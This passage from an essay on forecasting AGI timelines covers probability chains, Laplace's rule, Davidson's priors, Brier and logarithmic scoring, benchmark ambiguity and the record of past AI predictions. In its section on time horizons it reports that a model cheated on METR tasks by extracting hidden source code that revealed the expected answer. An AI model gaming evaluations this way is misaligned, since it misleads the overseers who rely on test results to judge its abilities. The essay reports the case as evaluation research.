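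The probability of each step has to be conditional on the earlier ones, meaning that we estimate it as if those steps had already happened. Suppose someone gives human-level machines by 2060 a 20 per cent chance and rapidly self-improving machines by 2060 a 10 per cent chance. The 10 per cent already includes the doubt about whether human-level machines will exist, so multiplying the two figures to get 2 per cent counts that doubt twice. The correct calculation multiplies 20 per cent by the chance of self-improvement if human-level machines exist, which is 50 per cent, and gives the original 10 per cent.

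Yudkowsky thought that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise teaches us less than living through one. A sceptic who saw human-level machines in 2060 would have learned that many expected obstacles could be overcome, and would probably be less confident that the next one would hold.

A chain can also leave out alternative routes. Human-level AI might come from something other than language models, as LeCun expects. Suppose language models have a 30 per cent chance of producing it by some date, and other methods have a 20 per cent chance if language models fail. The total is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent a sceptic would get by considering only language models.

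Nielsen's chain has a gap of this kind if we use it for transformative AI in general. One commenter observed that human-level software could change the world without becoming more intelligent, because its owners could copy it instantly and run it faster. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable. Even his most sceptical figures imply a 9 per cent chance of human-level computers that do not rapidly improve themselves. If such computers had only a one-in-ten chance of transforming the world, they would add 0.9 percentage points to the probability of transformative AI, more than four times the 0.2 per cent that Nielsen calculated for the singularity.

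Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that people prefer middling numbers. Someone reluctant to go above 0.8 for any step will give a ten-step event at most an 11 per cent chance, and a determined sceptic can always lower the estimate by adding another step. People who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, since they have learned to distrust figures like 0.95. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by listing ten routes to AGI, giving each a 10 per cent chance and treating them as independent, which produces a total of 65 per cent. If one common obstacle would block most of the routes, the true figure may be little more than 10 per cent.

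Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate probabilities in this way. That goes too far, as the blogger jefftk argued in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had singled out jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In reply, jefftk said he had made the probability of each step conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For example, he had given little weight to the worry that simulating a frozen brain would cost too much, because a society able to do it would very probably have cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes to revival, and put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1 per cent. He admitted that his first version had contained so many "other reasons" for failure that they added up to 75 per cent.

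He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will buy by multiplying the fractions that pass each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. But a business can usually measure those fractions, whereas we don't have repeated attempts to build AGI from which to measure how often each step succeeds. For AI, a list of steps is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. The probabilities have to come from another source, and past cases are the obvious one.

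### Laplace's rule

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and began by assuming that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years without an event, the chance that it happens in the next year is therefore 1/(n+2). Extending this over several years gives a simple formula:

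chance of success within m years = m/(n+m+1)

AI became an organised field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12 per cent. But we could also count from 2012, when deep learning began to take over the field, if we think earlier failures are weak evidence about present methods. With 14 years of failure, the chance rises to 10/25, or 40 per cent.

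A sceptic might prefer to count transformations of the whole economy. There have been two in some 10,000 years, the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution. Two in a thousand decades is 0.2 per cent per decade. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary decade with a transformation and one without, raises this to 0.3 per cent.

The highest of these answers is 200 times the lowest. They differ because AGI belongs to several reference classes. It is a goal that researchers have pursued since 1956, a possible product of methods that have dominated since 2012, and perhaps the third great transformation of the economy. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference-class problem. An insurer faces it when deciding whether a smoker who runs marathons is more like other smokers or other runners.

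Laplace's rule can give almost any answer, depending on the starting date. A forecaster who starts counting at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gets a 67 per cent probability for the next ten years. A sceptic who starts in about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, gets less than 3 per cent.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), the Open Philanthropy report behind some of Karnofsky's estimates, Davidson tried to use past cases more carefully. Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how many researchers and how much computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater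 cost.

Laplace's rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thought too high. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 per cent. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds so fast, so even our hermit would know that these figures were far too high.

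Davidson replaced the 50 per cent with a lower first-year chance. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes m/(n+m+N−1), and Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The next table applies the new formula to the ten years from 2026.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
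| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The choice between 1956 and 2012 makes a large difference under Laplace's rule but little with a realistic first-year chance. Much of the 40 per cent came from assuming that a new method had an even chance of producing AGI in its first year.

The table also shows that the failures since 1956 give a sceptic little support. If the first-year chance was one in 1,000, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to one in 1,070. If it was one in 100, they lower it to one in 170. The failures are mainly evidence against expecting success quickly. In this model, someone who gives AGI a 1 per cent chance in the next decade must have thought at the outset that it would probably take about a thousand years. They may have had good reasons to think so, but those reasons can't include failures that came later.

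A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called the model useless, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI. But we can avoid the phrase. Under the model, a first-year chance of one in 300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, and people can reasonably argue about whether 299 years was a sensible guess in 1956.

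Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-year chance. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that an established scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he lowered the estimate to a 25 per cent chance within a century, which corresponds to one in 300 for the first year.

The best data came from mathematics, where about one in 170 notable unsolved conjectures is solved in a given year. But Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI and called this the least informative of the four. Forecasters often have to choose between cases with good records and cases that resemble AGI.

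Davidson also considered inventions that transformed work and society, and again counted two. If every year since the start of farming had the same chance of producing one, that chance would be about one in 5,000. He instead assumed that the chance rises with the amount of technological progress in a year. Since most progress is recent, this raised the figure to about one in 130 for a modern year, or between 7 and 8 per cent a decade. He treated this as an upper limit for AGI, because the next transformative invention might be something else. The same two events therefore give either 0.2 per cent or more than 7 per cent a decade, depending on whether a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the twentieth century. It should probably count for less, because far fewer people were inventing things then.

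Davidson used the remaining class as a check. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and giving each a high chance would have meant expecting a transformation every few years. He weighed all four classes informally and settled on a first-year chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100. His best guess was one in 300, which gave a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

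Davidson's final estimate of 8 per cent was higher than his estimate based on calendar years, because counting years doesn't account for how fast the effort was growing. He got 8 per cent when he treated each 1 per cent increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, and 15 per cent when he used the computing power behind the largest AI system instead. For his final estimate, he averaged the three approaches, with some allowance for the possibility that AGI is impossible. With inputs he considered extreme but still reasonable, the answer ranged from 1 to 18 per cent.

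He also divided AGI into several necessary, independent achievements, as someone who thinks it requires a long chain of steps would. But he kept the overall chance of success in the first hundred years at 25 per cent, so each achievement had to become more likely as their number grew. With two achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent, and with a hundred it reached 6.9 per cent, because success had become less likely in the early years and more likely in later ones. Dividing an event into many steps lowers its probability only if we let the overall chance of success fall.

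Davidson's report is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast. It left out what AI systems could do, and in 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent. But his model also leaves out AI progress since 2021, so 4.6 per cent is not a complete estimate today.

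### What a reference class can settle

Experience alone can't justify an extremely low prior, such as one in a hundred quintillion, for a broad claim. If something has not happened in a thousand decades, Laplace's rule still gives it about a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in the next one. To go much lower, a sceptic needs a reason why the event can't happen, or the claim must be so specific that it would be false in most possible futures.

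A reference class also has to match the claim in dispute. The two transformations in 10,000 years are some evidence of how often the whole economy changes, so a sceptic can reasonably cite them against a forecast of explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about whether a machine will match people at intellectual work. Someone who uses the 0.2 per cent figure against AGI itself assumes that AGI would transform the economy, which many sceptics deny.

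Counting past cases can't settle whether the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 1 per cent or 12 per cent, because both figures come from defensible ways of describing the same history. Davidson thought a reasonable person could raise or lower his first-year chance by a factor of three or more. People who start this far apart can still agree that 0.001 per cent is too low and that the historical record alone doesn't justify 90 per cent.

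Specific evidence should override the reference class when it shows how this case differs from the others. Once Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, we should use that date rather than the history of consumer electronics. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Its age alone would suggest that it will last about another month, but we know that builders intend buildings to last for decades. If we can measure a project's progress and its speed, as engineers long could with the number of transistors on a chip, those measurements are usually a better guide than how long other projects took. For AGI, this depends on whether the available measurements track progress towards it, which is much harder to establish than the number of transistors on a chip.

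Forecasters shouldn't count evidence again if they have already used it to choose a reference class. A forecaster who starts counting in 2012 because deep learning has worked so well has already used that success to reach 40 per cent, and can't use it again to go higher. Similarly, a sceptic who chooses a first-year chance of one in 1,000 because AI has proved so difficult has already counted the failures since 1956, and can't use them again to go lower.

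## How is a forecast graded, and can it be graded before it is due?

If two people still disagree widely about the chance of AGI after considering past cases, their forecasting records might show whose judgment to trust. Grading a record means deciding whether each predicted event happened, then comparing the outcomes with the probabilities the person gave. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but deciding what happened is often harder. Most AGI forecasts also aren't due for years.

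### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, but wouldn't be astonished if it did. We can therefore check the figure only as part of a group of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, events they give an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time, and so on.

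Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster might say 60 per cent on half the days and zero on the rest, and be equally well calibrated.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of this difference. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

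Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Saying "30 per cent" every morning earns 0.21, while the better forecaster gets 0.12.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives people a reason to be honest. If the score were the plain difference, someone who believed an event had a 30 per cent chance would expect to score 0.42 by saying so and 0.30 by saying zero. Lower scores are better, so they would do better to say zero. With squares, they expect 0.21 by saying 30 per cent and 0.30 by saying zero.

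I. J. Good proposed another honest rule, the logarithmic score, in 1952. It is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, averaged over all questions. The two rules differ most for people who are nearly certain. Noah Smith gave AI doom a 0.1 per cent chance and Prakash Narayanan gave it "literally zero". If doom happened, their Brier scores would both be about 1, but Smith's logarithmic score would be 6.9 and Narayanan's would be infinite.

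Suppose a forecaster and a sceptic answer ten similar questions about what AI will be able to do by a certain date. The forecaster says 30 per cent every time and the sceptic says 2 per cent.

| Events that happen, out of ten | Forecaster's Brier score | Sceptic's Brier score | Forecaster's logarithmic score | Sceptic's logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.0004 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
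| 1 | 0.130 | 0.096 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.61 | 1.19 |

Under either rule, the sceptic scores better if one event happens, and the forecaster scores better if two do. The result therefore depends on a single event out of ten, and whether that event happens may be luck. If each event really had a 10 per cent chance, independently of the others, the sceptic's 2 per cent would be closer to the truth than the forecaster's 30. But the forecaster would still score better about 26 per cent of the time, because two or more events would happen.

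A single miss is weaker evidence than a single hit. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by only 1.4 to 1. If it does, the ratio favours the forecaster by 15 to 1. But even if all the sceptic's 2 per cent figures are correct, about one in fifty of those events should happen, and the forecaster's supporters can easily pick out that one afterwards.

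Real questions about AI are also far from independent. If progress slows, many forecasts will fail together, so ten misses may be little more evidence than two or three. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Deciding whether it happened

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) grades the previous year's predictions and makes new ones for the coming year, so his annual report is a useful example of how much the criteria matter.

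One of Benaich's 2025 predictions was that AI agents would start doing people's shopping on a large scale. Agents did buy things, but they met none of the thresholds he had set, which included 5 per cent of a large retailer's online sales, so he recorded a miss. He also predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard. He counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in one ranking for web development, although it didn't lead consistently elsewhere. A prediction about American opposition to data centres got only a "partial" because, as the State of AI Report explains, it also included an effect on the 2026 election results.

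Of the ten predictions for 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. The success rate is 20 per cent if partials count for nothing, or 45 per cent if they count as half. For the 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, only eight of which were partials, the State of AI Report gives corresponding rates of 53 and 59 per cent.

In the State of AI Report, Benaich's last prediction for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), sorts the nine new predictions by how easy they are to check. Anyone can look up whether an American state has passed a law about consumers' AI agents. It is harder to check whether someone has stolen a leading model's complete weights (the numbers that make it work), because the victim may keep quiet. Lee calls "AGI 2027" ungradable because at the end of 2027 one person could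 say that AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and neither could prove the other wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition in its surveys of experts and superforecasters (people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Lee reports that the definition requires AI to outperform an expert in the top tenth in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Part of the gap between these dates and Benaich's may be real disagreement about AI, but we can't tell how much without knowing what he means by AGI.

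People also quote the panel's median date of 2050 for AGI without mentioning that it is conditional. It assumes that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts gave that an 80 per cent chance. Their forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so they expect AGI to become more likely than not only after that date.

Other definitions would produce other dates. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* founded, forecasts when an "automated coder" could do an AI laboratory's programming in place of people. Kokotajlo's median date is mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a survey question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

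Lee concedes that leaving AGI undefined might be the honest choice while nobody agrees on a definition, because the definition largely determines the predicted date. But a forecaster can adopt a definition for one forecast without claiming that everyone else should use it.

### One model, several scores

Forecasters often try to avoid arguments about definitions by predicting a number that someone else will measure. But the number can still depend on choices that nobody thought to specify.

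METR, a non-profit, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. It gives models software tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure (its usual practice), 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A forecast that some model would pass a time horizon of 24 hours by July 2026 could therefore have been right or wrong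 depending on how cheating was counted.

None of these methods is clearly correct. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes several of the longest tasks, and METR's range for that estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

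The required success rate also matters. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected to the alarm over a time horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because the model had to succeed only half the time. At 80 per cent success, its horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Marcus is right that the longer horizon is weak evidence of reliability, but someone tracking progress can use either rate as long as they use the same one throughout.

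The estimates are also noisy. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

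*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two very different scores for the model on the same test. The test, which ARC Prize runs, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

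ARC Prize thinks the two set-ups measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Anyone forecasting that AI would reach 90 per cent by the end of 2026 would have needed to specify which set-up counted.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only the older model's score came from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. With the same set-up, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large. The effect of the set-up shouldn't have surprised anyone by then, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had appeared in July.

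Even a perfect score wouldn't have settled whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it warned when it launched the test that mastering it would not be proof of AGI.

### Grades before the due date

A forecast about 2035 usually implies something about the years before it. Someone who expects AGI by then will probably expect AI to handle longer and longer tasks, so we can check indicators like this before 2035.

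An indicator is useful only if the forecaster and the sceptic expect different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks (standard tests). But it notes that someone can expect equally fast progress and still give a late date for human-level AI, because they think benchmarks miss much of what matters. High scores would then confirm that person's short-term forecast but hardly count against their late date.

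The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the best time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The experts probably underestimated AI on that measure, but this counts against their date of 2050 only to the extent that they based it on time horizons.

Most indicators also come from tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's latest tests include some that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

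Results from real work can differ considerably from benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded alone on 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That is still less than half, although METR had estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours for a February model. The tasks aren't the same, and OpenAI's success rates varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for one kind of programming. A sceptic can fairly say that the benchmark overstates what AI does at work, but a forecaster can reply that the success rate at work doubled in seven months.

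Forecasters can also make their forecasts conditional. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 60 per cent chance if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by the end of 2028, and a 10 per cent chance if it can't. If they think AI has a 40 per cent chance of doing so, their overall forecast for AGI is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30 per cent. In 2029 we can grade the 40 per cent forecast and check whether they change their AGI forecast to 60 or 10 per cent, as they promised.

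Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing on such triggers in advance. Theirs include AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They think either would force people to revise the assumptions behind later dates. Part of a conditional forecast still can't be graded early, because nobody can check the 60 per cent before 2035, or at all if AI can't do the projects by 2028.

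### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so marking it true or false as a whole would teach us little. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead measures how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. It gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure the project later revised upwards.

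In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

That one percentage covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. Averaging a revenue forecast that was too low with a valuation forecast that was too high can make both look roughly right.

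The average also depends on how the authors weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting all the predictions equally gives a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors preferred to average by category because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI's abilities than the other measures.

For coding time horizons, they had to choose which forecast to grade. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their April 2025 timelines model, but 0.66 times the pace of the line they had published, which contained an error. Forecasters should normally be graded on what they published, since otherwise they can correct a forecast once they know the result. The 1.04 figure is still useful for judging the underlying model.

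The result for "uplift", meaning how much AI tools speed up the software side of AI research, is even harder to interpret. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said the grade was as low as 17 per cent mostly because they had revised their estimate of the level of uplift rather than of its growth rate. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year.

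Suppose someone predicts that AI will raise the speed of research from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal, then learns that the speed actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2. There has been no progress if we measure from the original starting point of 1.2, but progress has run at two-thirds of the predicted pace if we measure from the corrected starting point of 1.0.

The most serious limit is that the scenario's predictions for 2025 were uncontroversial. Its boldest claim is that AI will later automate AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. A critic like Thorstad, who expects growth to slow down, could have made much the same predictions for 2025. The year's results are therefore only weak evidence about the intelligence explosion, though they are good evidence about the date.

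Other people have graded the same scenario very differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged in autumn 2025 that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 were "substantially vindicated", with reality about a month behind. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's figures for real research work and concluded that the scenario dramatically overestimates what AI can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic and placed reality several months ahead of the scenario. The graders used different indicators and wrote at different times.

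Authors who grade themselves have a reason to be generous, especially with descriptions that contain no numbers. The AI Futures Project judged most of these descriptions to be on pace, and admitted that one passage was already true when it was published. But its overall grade was harsher than that of *Checking in on AI-2027*, and it chose 65 per cent when it could have defended 75 or 84. It also published its predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so critics can recalculate the grade.

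It is even better if someone other than the forecaster writes the questions and decides the outcomes. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence entered predictions for 2025 in a survey run by the group Sage, which later announced the answers. The forecaster then had to admit being too optimistic about benchmarks and much too cautious about revenue.

### What both sides have to write down

A gradable forecast specifies an event, a date, a probability, and who or what will decide whether the event happened. If it relies on a test, it should specify the test's version, set-up and success rate, and what to do if the test stops working. A long-range forecast should also include what the forecaster expects to see before the due date.

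Adding detail makes a forecast more likely to be wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges this, but he thinks specific possibilities are worth working out even when each is improbable. A reader comparing the records of a precise forecaster and a vague one should allow for the difference in detail, because otherwise the vague one will tend to look better.

Sceptics have to meet the same requirements when they make predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a good example. It calls Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" too imprecise to grade, so it restates the prediction in a form that events could prove false. It then describes what progress would have to look like for that version to come true, and gives it a probability of about 6 per cent. It also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

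In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He and Benaich may both claim in 2028 to have been right, even though their predictions seem to contradict each other, because Benaich never said what he meant. Marcus also graded his own 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 and counted 16 as correct. Some claims in his review of that year are easy to check, such as how many of a fixed list of tasks any AI system had solved. Others, such as the claim that agents didn't turn out to be reliable, depend on how often an agent may fail before we call it unreliable.

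A sceptic who says every January that AGI won't come that year will be right every year until it comes. Even a long run of correct predictions is weak evidence of whether AGI is 5 or 50 years away, since people who expect it in five years would have made the same predictions for most of those years.

Hanania could turn his question "Where is the growth?" into a proper forecast by giving, say, an 80 per cent chance that official figures will show American productivity growing by less than 2.5 per cent a year on average from 2027 to 2031. Someone who has suspended judgment doesn't have to give such a number, but they can't claim to have been right when somebody else's forecast fails.

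## Who has the better record, forecasters or doubters?

People who argue about AI often cite the other side's past mistakes. Sceptics quote the pioneers who expected thinking machines by the 1980s, and enthusiasts quote the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines two months before the Wright brothers flew. The quotations are mostly genuine, but they don't show how often each side has been right. To work that out, we need to know exactly what each person predicted and how many other predictions there were.

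### The pioneers of AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later, in 1997. Simon also made the most quoted early forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many such quotations for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 rather than the usual 1965.

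In context, Simon's forecast was milder. He expected people to keep many jobs, including some manual work and face-to-face services, because machines would have less of an advantage there, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But no machine in 1980 could do all the work a person could, so Simon's claim about capability was wrong even if his view of the job market was sensible.

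Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is about thirty years, he was wrong too. I. J. Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 also failed. In 1959 he had guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was 16 years later, at 1994, give or take ten years.

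In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected a supercomputer to match the human brain by about 2010. According to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, his hardware trend held but humanlike ability didn't come with it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that more computing power is enough only if AI needs no new ideas, which forecasters who argue like Moravec often don't try to show.

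These failures justify some doubt about confident dates, but they don't show that experts have promised human-level AI in every decade. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts he used contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

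Even during the optimistic years, many researchers were cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. If human-level AI still doesn't exist in 2026, the largest group was right.

### A database of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to study the record more systematically, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. The dates varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart.

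Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. They found that 34 per cent of expert predictions and 39 per cent of non-expert ones put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. They called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, and concluded that expertise added nothing because the two groups' answers were so similar.

This last conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. The study had used a column that recorded how someone reached a prediction, where "expert authority" apparently meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were among the people who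 appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. Fifty-four per cent of predictions by people working specifically on AGI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers and 13 per cent of those by people outside both AI and futurism. These differences don't show which group was more accurate. People who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so we would expect AGI researchers to give early dates whether or not they know more.

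AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a further clean-up that removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 were all more optimistic than the typical prediction, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. AI Impacts also found that surveys of similar people tended to give dates about a decade later than the public statements did. This is probably because people with surprising views are keener to publish them, whereas surveys also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

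The cleaned data still come from a narrow group. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A sceptic who says that dozens of forecasters have been wrong about AI may be counting the same few opinions many times.

Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions that AGI would arrive by a date that had already passed by 2012. All had failed, but until AGI exists, every such prediction must either have failed or not be due yet, so we would see no successes whether AGI was ten years away or a thousand.

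### Forecasts of other technologies

Predictions about other technologies avoid this problem, since some of those technologies have arrived. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that expert judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those about computers and communications were correct. In those fields, forecasters could extrapolate from steady improvements in cost and speed.

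Arb Research, a consultancy, graded predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky commissioned the study to find out whether people who think seriously about the distant future ever get it right. Arb searched the writers' work for predictions about the real world that had come due by the time of the study, marked each one, and set aside those that were ambiguous or near misses.

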